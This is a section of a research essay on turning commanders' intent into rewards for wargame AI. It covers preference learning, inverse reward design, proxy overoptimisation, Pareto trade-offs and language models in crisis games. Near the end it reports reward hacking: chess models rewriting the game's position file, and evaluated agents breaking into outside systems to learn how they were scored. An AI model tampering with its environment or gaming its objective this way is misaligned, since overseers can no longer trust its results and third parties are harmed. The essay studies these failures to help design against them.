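Officers who cannot write a formula for what they want can often say which of two games went better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to turn such choices into a reward. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns to predict rewards that fit these choices, and the agent trains on those rewards. The agent then produces new clips for people to compare.

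The network assumes that the probability of someone preferring clip A to clip B is

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R is the total predicted reward in a clip. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If A is ahead by 2 points, it is about 88 percent. Training adjusts the predicted rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

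Agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well on eight simulated robot tasks as agents trained on the real reward. On seven Atari games, agents trained with 5,500 comparisons had mixed results. A hopping robot learned to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward, from about 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

Commanders would need much more time. The clips lasted one or two seconds, and people usually answered in three to five seconds. An officer can tell little from two seconds of a battle about whether a relief column will get through. If an officer spends ten minutes on each replay, 700 comparisons of two replays each take about 233 hours. One-minute summaries would cut that to about 23 hours, but the officer would then judge only what the summaries include.

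Choosing the pairs carefully may reduce the number of comparisons needed. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) select batches of comparisons that should reveal the most about the underlying reward. They report that a small number of comparisons gave results competitive with ordinary training. Christiano and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler method, asking about clips on which several copies of the network disagreed, but this made the results worse in some tasks.

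The officers also can't do all their judging at the start. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only early in training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. The network had learned only part of the objective, and the agent then moved into situations nobody had judged.

A more serious risk is that agents learn what looks good to the assessor. If replays don't show fuel, for example, the agent has no reason to save any. A learned reward can also fail simply because an agent optimizes it too much. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a chatbot on a small model of human preferences and evaluated it with a larger, more reliable one. The larger model's rating of the chatbot fell from 16.37 before this training to 9.16 after it.

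Disagreement among commanders causes another problem. If half of them strongly prefer a bold attack and half a cautious one, the formula that best fits their choices gives both the same reward. The agent is then trained as if the choice didn't matter, although every commander thought it did. It would be better to train separate agents, or to settle what the mission is before collecting comparisons.

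No published wargame study appears to have trained an agent on commanders' comparisons, so nobody knows how many they would need to make.

### Treating the written score as evidence

A designer writes a score with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) therefore proposed that an agent should treat the score as evidence about what the designer wants, and rely on it mainly in similar situations.

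The method assumes that designers tend to write scores that produce good behaviour in their own test scenarios:

P(written score | true objective) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is how well an agent following the written score would do in those scenarios, judged by the true objective. β is how good the designer is at writing scores. The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer which objectives could have led to the written score.

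Suppose a designer writes a combat score for desert maps with no buildings. The designer's true objective might give houses no value, or it might subtract 50 points for each house damaged. Both objectives lead to the same behaviour in the desert, so the written score provides no evidence for one over the other. On a new map, a short cut through a village would gain 10 points and damage one house. An agent that takes the score literally uses the short cut, while one that plans for the worst plausible objective counts it as a loss of 40 points and goes round.

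Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map contained only dirt, grass and a target, but 5 percent of each test map was lava, which the designer had forgotten to penalize. Agents using the method avoided lava far better than agents that followed the score literally, even when the designer had given them no way to recognize it. The method worked less well when agents relied on a faulty terrain classifier to read the map.

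The weakness is that the agent avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. In combat, it might refuse to use a captured bridge because its training maps had none. The agent also needs a reference point for what counts as safe. If that is its starting position, it will tend to stay there when unsure. This is sensible for a robot near lava but could be fatal for a platoon under artillery fire. Asking a commander would often be better than guessing, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be important.

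The method also has to solve planning problems repeatedly while it works out the possible objectives, which is computationally feasible on a small grid but very hard in a large wargame. It fails if none of the objectives it considers is close to the true one.

An extension described in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) may suit military designers better. The designer writes a separate score for each scenario, and the program infers a common objective from all of them. A designer could write one score for a river crossing and another for a mountain pass, which is easier than finding one formula that works for both. But the method assumes that every score reflects the same true objective. If a rearguard needs the city until phase 8 and a relief column needs it at the end, the method would produce a meaningless compromise between the two.

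### Stopping early

An imperfect score may still be useful early in training, when an agent that learns to shoot and move better usually raises both its score and its value to the commander. Once it has made these easy improvements, it may be able to raise the score further only by taking units away from the city to do more damage elsewhere.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 × 14 squares, using proxies that differed from the true reward by varying amounts. In 19.3 percent of experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as the agents pursued the proxy harder.

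They also worked out when to stop. The designer first estimates θ, the largest plausible angle between the proxy and the true reward if both are drawn as arrows in the space of possible behaviour. An angle of zero means that they rank all policies identically. Training should stop when

(gain in proxy reward) / (change in behaviour) < sin θ × (steepest possible gain)

With θ at 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy is rising at less than half the steepest possible rate. With θ at 6 degrees, training continues until the proxy is rising at about a tenth of that rate. Training past the stopping point would start to lower at least one possible true reward within θ of the proxy.

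The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but the agents missed out on an average of 10 to 44 percent of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as performance on any plausible objective would fall, even if it would still improve on most of them. The guarantee also no longer holds if the designer underestimates θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgement where available, but a combat score would require many judgements, and measuring changes in behaviour across a billion states would take a lot of work and give noisy results.

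In a rougher but more practical version, the designer keeps whichever saved agent does best on a separate measure of the commander's intent, and uses a different measure for the final check. This would have worked for the StarCraft team that won almost every battle before it learned to farm shields, but not for Corbett's baseline squad if, as its results suggest, the squad never learned to win.

### Staying close to trusted play

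The designer can limit how far an agent departs from a policy that people already trust, instead of limiting how long it trains. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that a proxy usually looks sensible because it correlates with the true reward in ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed normally means shorter journeys. Agents trained on average speed blocked the slip roads, so that cars already on the motorway could go faster while others waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the link between speed and journey time seen in ordinary driving did not extend to it.

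Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise

J_proxy(π) − λ × √χ²

χ² measures how much more often the agent gets into particular situations than the trusted policy does. It is zero if both reach every situation equally often, and grows quickly when the agent seeks out situations that the trusted policy almost never reaches. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under trusted play, the theory sets λ in proportion to √(1 − r²), so a better proxy needs less restraint.

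Small differences between decisions can add up, so it is important to compare the resulting situations as well as the decisions. In a diabetes treatment simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Similarly, if a column turns towards the enemy slightly more often than a human commander would, it may end up far from the town it should protect.

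Here are the main results, measured by true reward, where higher is better. Traffic and diabetes are in thousands.

| Task | Trusted policy | Trained on proxy alone | Trained on proxy, staying close | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

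Keeping agents close to the trusted policy turned a large loss into a gain in every task. But these results use the best of several values of λ, which would be harder to pick without access to the true reward. In the traffic and diabetes tasks, the restrained agents achieved over 80 percent of the improvement that came from training on the true reward. In the pandemic task, where the agent set lockdown rules, they achieved only 11 percent, probably because the best policy was too different from the trusted one.

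In a combat simulation, the trusted policy could come from human players, for example through recorded exercises, or from a scripted agent. Human players bring their habits with them, including those formed under peacetime safety rules. A script can supply unlimited games, and *BVR Sim* (2026), an air-combat simulator, already provides a scripted pilot's actions for agents to imitate. But a script that always makes the same move in the same position gives the method almost nothing to compare with, because any other move leads somewhere the script never goes and makes χ² infinite. The designer would first have to add some variety to the script.

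Corbett proposes using the squad leader's plan as an example for the agent, mainly to speed up training. One of the two methods only imitates the plan. The other also uses the mission reward, so it could improve on the plan but could also exploit any faults in the reward. Neither has yet been tested in the system.

An agent held close to familiar play produces fewer new ideas. A strong enough restraint would probably have kept Meta's Diplomacy agent from abandoning England, and Park's agent from sending its armoured company by the northern route. A designer who wants a reliable staff assistant may accept that, but it would defeat the purpose of a programme that looks for surprising enemy plans. A compromise is to train one agent with the restraint and one without, and have officers examine the games in which they differ most.

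### Showing the trade-offs

All these remedies still produce one number for the agent to maximise. The designer can also keep the measures apart and let the commander choose between plans. Suppose four plans for taking a city have these results:

| Plan | Chance of holding the city | Fit units left |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 90% | 1 |
| Staged attack | 55% | 3 |
| Night raid | 50% | 2 |
| Siege | 30% | 5 |

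The staged attack beats the night raid on both measures, so the commander can ignore the raid. None of the remaining plans beats another on both. They form a Pareto frontier, a set of plans in which switching from one to another can improve one measure only by worsening the other.

A weighted sum would never recommend the staged attack, whatever the weights. The staged attack scores higher than the assault only if a fit unit is worth at least 17.5 percentage points of the chance of holding the city, and higher than the siege only if a unit is worth at most 12.5. Yet a commander who needs three fit units for the next day would choose the staged attack.

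Weights also have to be set before anyone knows what the situation will require. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026) weights the result of the fight at 0.3, tactical advantage at 0.4 and avoiding threats at 0.3, values chosen by experiment and kept for every test. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that people's preferred trade-offs are usually unpredictable and change over time. One solution is to train agents that take the weights as an input. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) does this for trucks that must balance safety, time and energy. A commander could then change the weights and see a new plan without more training, but an agent that simply adds the weighted measures would still miss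 plans like the staged attack.

Some military work already presents trade-offs. *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026) calculates how well a defence against a swarm would perform with 1 to 70 defenders and plots the results as a curve. It also warns that an error in how the model treats losses can distort the whole curve and make a commander too optimistic about the forces required. Reporting measures separately therefore does not protect against a faulty simulator, nor does it prevent omissions, since a chart of losses and ground held leaves out civilians.

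A single score still has advantages. It makes agents easy to compare, as when Black ranked several over thousands of games. It allows automation, because a learning agent needs feedback after every step and no commander could give it millions of times. It is also fast, which matters to a platoon leader with six hours to plan. And a fixed formula is harder to manipulate than a page of charts, from which a staff can pick whichever measure favours the plan it already likes. In Vietnam, more than a hundred measures did not help commanders see what was going wrong.

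With a single score, a programmer usually decides in advance how much each outcome is worth. Bunch and colleagues expect that people will be reluctant to trust reinforcement learning in processes too large for them to evaluate. If a commander sees only that one plan scores 340 and another 280, they can only accept or reject the ranking. To decide whether the first plan is acceptable, they need to know its likely result, for example that it will probably take the city but leave only one fit unit.

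Designers can combine the two approaches by training on a single score, ideally with firm limits on the things a commander would never trade, and recording each part of the score separately, as *BVR Sim* does. The commander then sees three or four plans with a few measures for each, including at least one measure that the agent was not trained to improve.

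## Language-model players given written orders

A language model can plan directly from a written order, so nobody has to turn the order into points first. If the gap between intent and score came only from that conversion, written orders would close it. Several studies since 2024 have had language models plan or play simulated conflicts. They offer some evidence on whether written orders do close the gap, although researchers designed most of them to measure something else.

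### Plans for TigerClaw from a mission text

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a written mission for TigerClaw, the Army's StarCraft scenario. Blue was to cross the river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and finally seize an objective called Lion East. The model also received a description of the terrain, a list of every unit and extracts from military doctrine. Within seconds it produced one command for each of Blue's 16 units, either to advance to a point and fight anything on the way or to attack a particular enemy. The units followed those commands until the battle ended. A second version, built on GPT-4 with vision, also received a picture of the battlefield.

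Goecks and Waytowich judged the plans by the scenario's score, which adds 10 points for each crossing or kill and subtracts 10 for each retreat or loss. The score differs from the order in two ways. Seizing Lion East, the order's final aim, earns no points, and Blue's losses lower the score although the order does not mention them. The prompts did not include the points, so the model could not have aimed for them.

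Each version wrote five plans, and Goecks and Waytowich simulated each plan ten times. Without human help, the text-only version earned more reward on average than all four reinforcement-learning agents from the earlier TigerClaw work, and the version with vision roughly equalled them. After a person commented on the plans, the best version came within 3.4 percent of a human expert's average.

The language model's plans scored higher than the trained agents did but lost more Blue units, while destroying about as many Red ones. The best trained agent lost only about three units a battle. Apart from casualties, the score depends only on river crossings, so the language model's lead must have come mainly from getting more units across. One extra crossing cancels one extra loss, so a unit that crosses, destroys one enemy and then dies still adds 10 points. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that losses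 were high because the model gave its commands only once, while the other players could react throughout the battle.

The human comments show the other difference between order and score. In the first round, the person told the model to send both Blue aviation units against Red's aviation. In the second, the person told it to send only the scout to the northern bridge and to split the remaining ground units into two groups, which would advance on Red's two artillery units. Average reward rose, but if the model followed these comments literally, no unit had orders to go to Lion East unless the artillery happened to be there. Goecks and Waytowich conclude that the plans were aligned with the commander's intent. The model did follow the comments, but the reward is no evidence that Blue would have taken the objective. An easy check would have been to record whether a Blue unit was on Lion East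 at the end.

The approach does remove the problem of a training reward that differs from the score, because the language model had no training in the scenario. The best of the trained agents needed 112,000 simulated battles, and could have stumbled on a loophole in any of them and learned to repeat it.

### How four crisis games defined success

In crisis games, language models run governments instead of battalions, and researchers have mostly studied how readily they escalate. Escalation alone is not specification gaming, which requires an objective that the model can meet without doing what was intended.

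*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, interacting over 14 turns. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues) compared models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports on a game at George Mason University in which ChatGPT played Russia against officers from NATO countries.

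| Study | Models | Goal given to the players | How the researchers judged play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat, GPT-4 Base | Written national goals, with no win condition | An escalation score that the models never saw |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Three ranked priorities from the president, with no score | Comparison with the experts' choices |
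| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | National stakes, with territory deciding the winner | Wins, escalation and the models' reasoning |
| Wolfe | ChatGPT 4.0 | Weighted Russian priorities, with a penalty for escalation | Experts' opinions of how plausible it was |

### Escalation that no score rewarded

Rivera and colleagues let each nation choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios. In the neutral scenario, which began without any attack, GPT-3.5 took an average of 1.2 nuclear actions per simulation and Llama 2 Chat took 0.4. GPT-4 and Claude 2 took none in any scenario. GPT-4 Base, which had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, took about 20.

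The models were not rewarded for any of this, so it was not specification gaming. Something similar may have happened, because the models saw how their actions changed figures such as military capacity, and every model built up its forces. Rivera and colleagues speculate that the models equated military spending with security, but nobody had asked the models to increase military capacity.

The researchers' own score can be similar for models that behave very differently. It gives 4 points for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear action, and subtracts 2 for de-escalation, so fifteen acts of posturing count as much as one nuclear attack. In the neutral scenario, GPT-3.5 averaged 20.9 and GPT-4 Base 19.1, a difference well within the margin of error, although GPT-4 Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions. The published counts imply that about half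 of GPT-3.5's score came from posturing. Someone choosing the safer model by average score would have had no reason to avoid GPT-4 Base, which launched 20 nuclear attacks. Rivera and colleagues also publish the separate counts, which show the difference clearly.

Lamparth and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of a written order. Their players advised the president during a confrontation near Taiwan, with three priorities in order of importance: protect the lives of American service members, minimise damage to the carrier group, and avoid escalating the crisis. The researchers also ran the models without these priorities, so comparing the two sets of runs shows what difference the priorities made.

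Adding written orders made GPT-3.5 more aggressive. It chose to fire at Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per hundred, and to let a new AI-controlled weapon fire automatically in about 14 more. GPT-4 did not fire more often, but it chose each of two options for holding fire in 24 fewer games per hundred. Although the orders included avoiding escalation, they made both models less restrained in the first of the game's two moves. They had no significant effect in the second.

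The models may have followed the ranking literally. In a strict ranking, any gain in the crew's safety outweighs any amount of escalation, which is a more extreme trade-off than most designers would put in a score. A president who lists three priorities probably doesn't intend them to be applied that strictly. All the human teams received the priorities, so it is unknown whether the priorities made the experts more aggressive too.

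Lamparth and colleagues, however, found no significant difference in behavior between simulated teams whose players were all described as strict pacifists and teams whose players were all described as aggressive sociopaths. A designer therefore can't assume that a sentence added to an order will work as intended, or have any effect, without running the same game with and without it. Both studies used models from 2023, so the escalation rates they found are a poor guide to current models, but running the game both ways would be just as useful with a newer model.

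### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne's game did have a winner. Each turn, both models chose simultaneously from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population. The models saw a description of each option but not its assigned number, such as 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for full nuclear war. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the difference. A side won immediately if its lead became large enough. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end won.

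One rule made nuclear use even more attractive. Payne counted a threat against cities, worth 850, as only 350 until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Leaving aside the game's other adjustments, a limited first strike therefore tripled the difference between a player making that threat and an enemy fighting an all-out conventional war, from 250 to 750. Payne reasonably wanted threats to carry less weight until somebody had shown a willingness to act, but the rule also rewards a player for starting a nuclear war.

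The models could not see these numbers, but they saw every earlier choice and the balance of territory, so they could work out that the more forceful side gained ground. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they thought any concession would ruin their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, a player who concedes loses territory unless the opponent concedes at least as much.

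GPT-5.2 changed most when a game had a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended games and in all eight with a deadline. Against the other models, it won none of its four open-ended games and six of its eight with a deadline. A player behind on territory at the deadline is certain to lose, so the change looks like a response to the win condition. But the scenarios with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In one, Payne told both players that success required "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent could strike, so a model that then launched a nuclear attack was following its orders. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. A cleaner test would keep the text and change only the rule for winning, for example so that both sides lose if either uses a nuclear weapon.

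Of the four crisis games, this one comes closest to specification gaming. Governments want their countries to survive, and Payne describes territory as a stand-in for strategic advantage. Under the rules, a side that launches a full nuclear attack alone gains territory, and the result is mutual destruction only if both sides choose such an attack in the same turn. However, Payne built the game to observe how models reason, not to get a particular outcome from them. The nuclear strikes show what this win condition encourages, but they are weak evidence of what the same models would do under a different one.

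GPT-5.2 had the reverse problem in its open-ended games. It often wrote that its aim was to recover territory while avoiding nuclear use, and it lost. Payne suspects that its restraint came from training on human feedback. GPT-5.2 scored badly, but a real government might well have preferred its play. Language models already have preferences that are not in the order or the score, and these may bring a model's play closer to what a commander wants or take it farther away.

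### A cautious Russia

The organisers of a wargame at George Mason University in November 2025 wanted ChatGPT to behave as Russia would. Fifteen officers from 12 countries played NATO over five turns. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The prompt gave ChatGPT weights for Russian institutions and a penalty for escalation, calculated as the average of three risks: NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

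According to Wolfe, ChatGPT blocked a Norwegian boarding party with armed coast guard ships, invented a legal basis for the platform and cut energy exports, but stayed below the level of open war. The officers found much of this realistic and hard to respond to. Specialists on Russia thought ChatGPT was too logical and measured, because it never made a nuclear threat or acted out of proportion, which they would have expected Russian leaders to do at times.

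Wolfe gives the escalation penalty as one likely cause, because it rewarded caution. If that is right, ChatGPT satisfied the objective as written but missed what the organisers wanted. This would be a mild case of specification gaming, unusual because it led to caution. The other likely cause is that language models tend towards reasoned, consensus-style answers whatever the prompt. Running the game again without the penalty would help separate the two causes. The penalty was also a doubtful measure of danger because it averaged three risks, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A move with a 0.9 risk of NATO retaliation and no other risk would average 0.3, the same as a move with a 0.3 risk on all three.

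The prompt lacked an end state, which every statement of commander's intent should contain. ChatGPT had Russia's priorities but no description of what Russia wanted to achieve by the end of the crisis. At one point it proposed an Arctic environmental conference under the United Nations, which seemed to serve no purpose. Wolfe recommends setting a clear strategic objective at the start, so that evaluators can judge the moves against it.

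### Losing at Civilization, cheating at chess

A model may also know what it is supposed to achieve and still fail. A player can win the strategy game Civilization VI in six ways, including conquest, science and culture. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) ran 23 games in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 or Kimi K2.5 played against the game's built-in opponents. The models had a written guide of more than 200 lines, which advised them to check every 20 turns how close each rival was to each kind of victory.

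The models checked only every 30 to 75 turns, and lost 20 of the 23 games. In all 20 defeats, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them the model never checked during that time. The three models with enough data also carried out only 48 to 66 percent of what they had said they would do in the next ten turns, counting partly completed actions as half. Founding a second city was among the commitments they dropped.

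The models lost through poor play rather than a faulty objective. Andrews and colleagues wanted them to win, and the game rewarded winning. Even a player that uses nuclear weapons to stop a rival's cultural victory, then loses to a diplomatic victory it never checked for, has pursued the right objective badly. Andrews and colleagues add that more frequent checks might not have prevented the losses, and that dropping a plan is sometimes sensible.

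In a wargame, forgetting an order could look like disobedience. If a model shells a village it was ordered to spare, it may have judged the village worth sacrificing, or it may have lost track of an order it read 200 turns earlier. The designer can replay the decision with a reminder of the order just before it. If the model then spares the village, forgetting is the likelier explanation, and repeating the order every turn may be enough to fix the problem.

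Chess provides a much clearer case of gaming. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), researchers at Palisade Research told models to win against a powerful chess engine and let them run commands on the computer. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 often tried to tamper with the game, for example by rewriting the file that stored the position. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried this only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. A model could satisfy the plain-English order as written by replacing the position with a winning one, although a person would have understood that the order meant winning by playing chess.

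A wargame model with similar access could destroy an enemy brigade by deleting it from the simulator's files. An order forbidding this would help, but denying the model access to the files is safer. In a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, AI agents broke into an outside company's systems. The evaluator METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them.

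### What a written order leaves open

Written orders are still ambiguous. "Hold the city for the relief column" might mean keeping a garrison there throughout, or only controlling the city when the column arrives. Human subordinates can ask which is meant, and so can a language model if the designer lets it. The designer can also reuse the ranking test by giving the model the order and the six short game histories from earlier, without scores, and asking it to rank them. If it ranks game A, in which Blue takes the city early and loses it, above game B, in which Blue takes it late and keeps it, the model has misunderstood the mission. The test takes minutes and needs no training, but a model that passes may still play badly or forget the order halfway through.

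Orders also omit limits that their writers take for granted. The mission text for TigerClaw told Blue to destroy all hostile forces. It set no limit on Blue's losses and did not mention the neutral city that Red occupies. A language model may apply some of these limits because of its general training, as GPT-5.2 did when it confined its nuclear strikes to military targets, but the chess games show that this is unreliable. Important limits should be written into the order and, where possible, built into the simulator.

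Finally, someone still has to grade the model, which usually reintroduces a numerical score. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), who built a separate benchmark also called *CivBench*, consider wins and losses too rare a signal in games of Civilization V that last hundreds of turns. They train a program to estimate each player's chance of victory from the game state at each turn. The estimate is useful for comparing models, but it is another proxy, and a developer who keeps whichever model or prompt scores highest will also be selecting for the program's mistakes.

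Training on a score would have a stronger effect. Suppose a developer trains a language model to play Atlatl, with the relief column's order in every prompt and the ordinary game score as the reward. Game A scores higher than game B, so training would favour the play in game A, even though the order calls for the play in game B.
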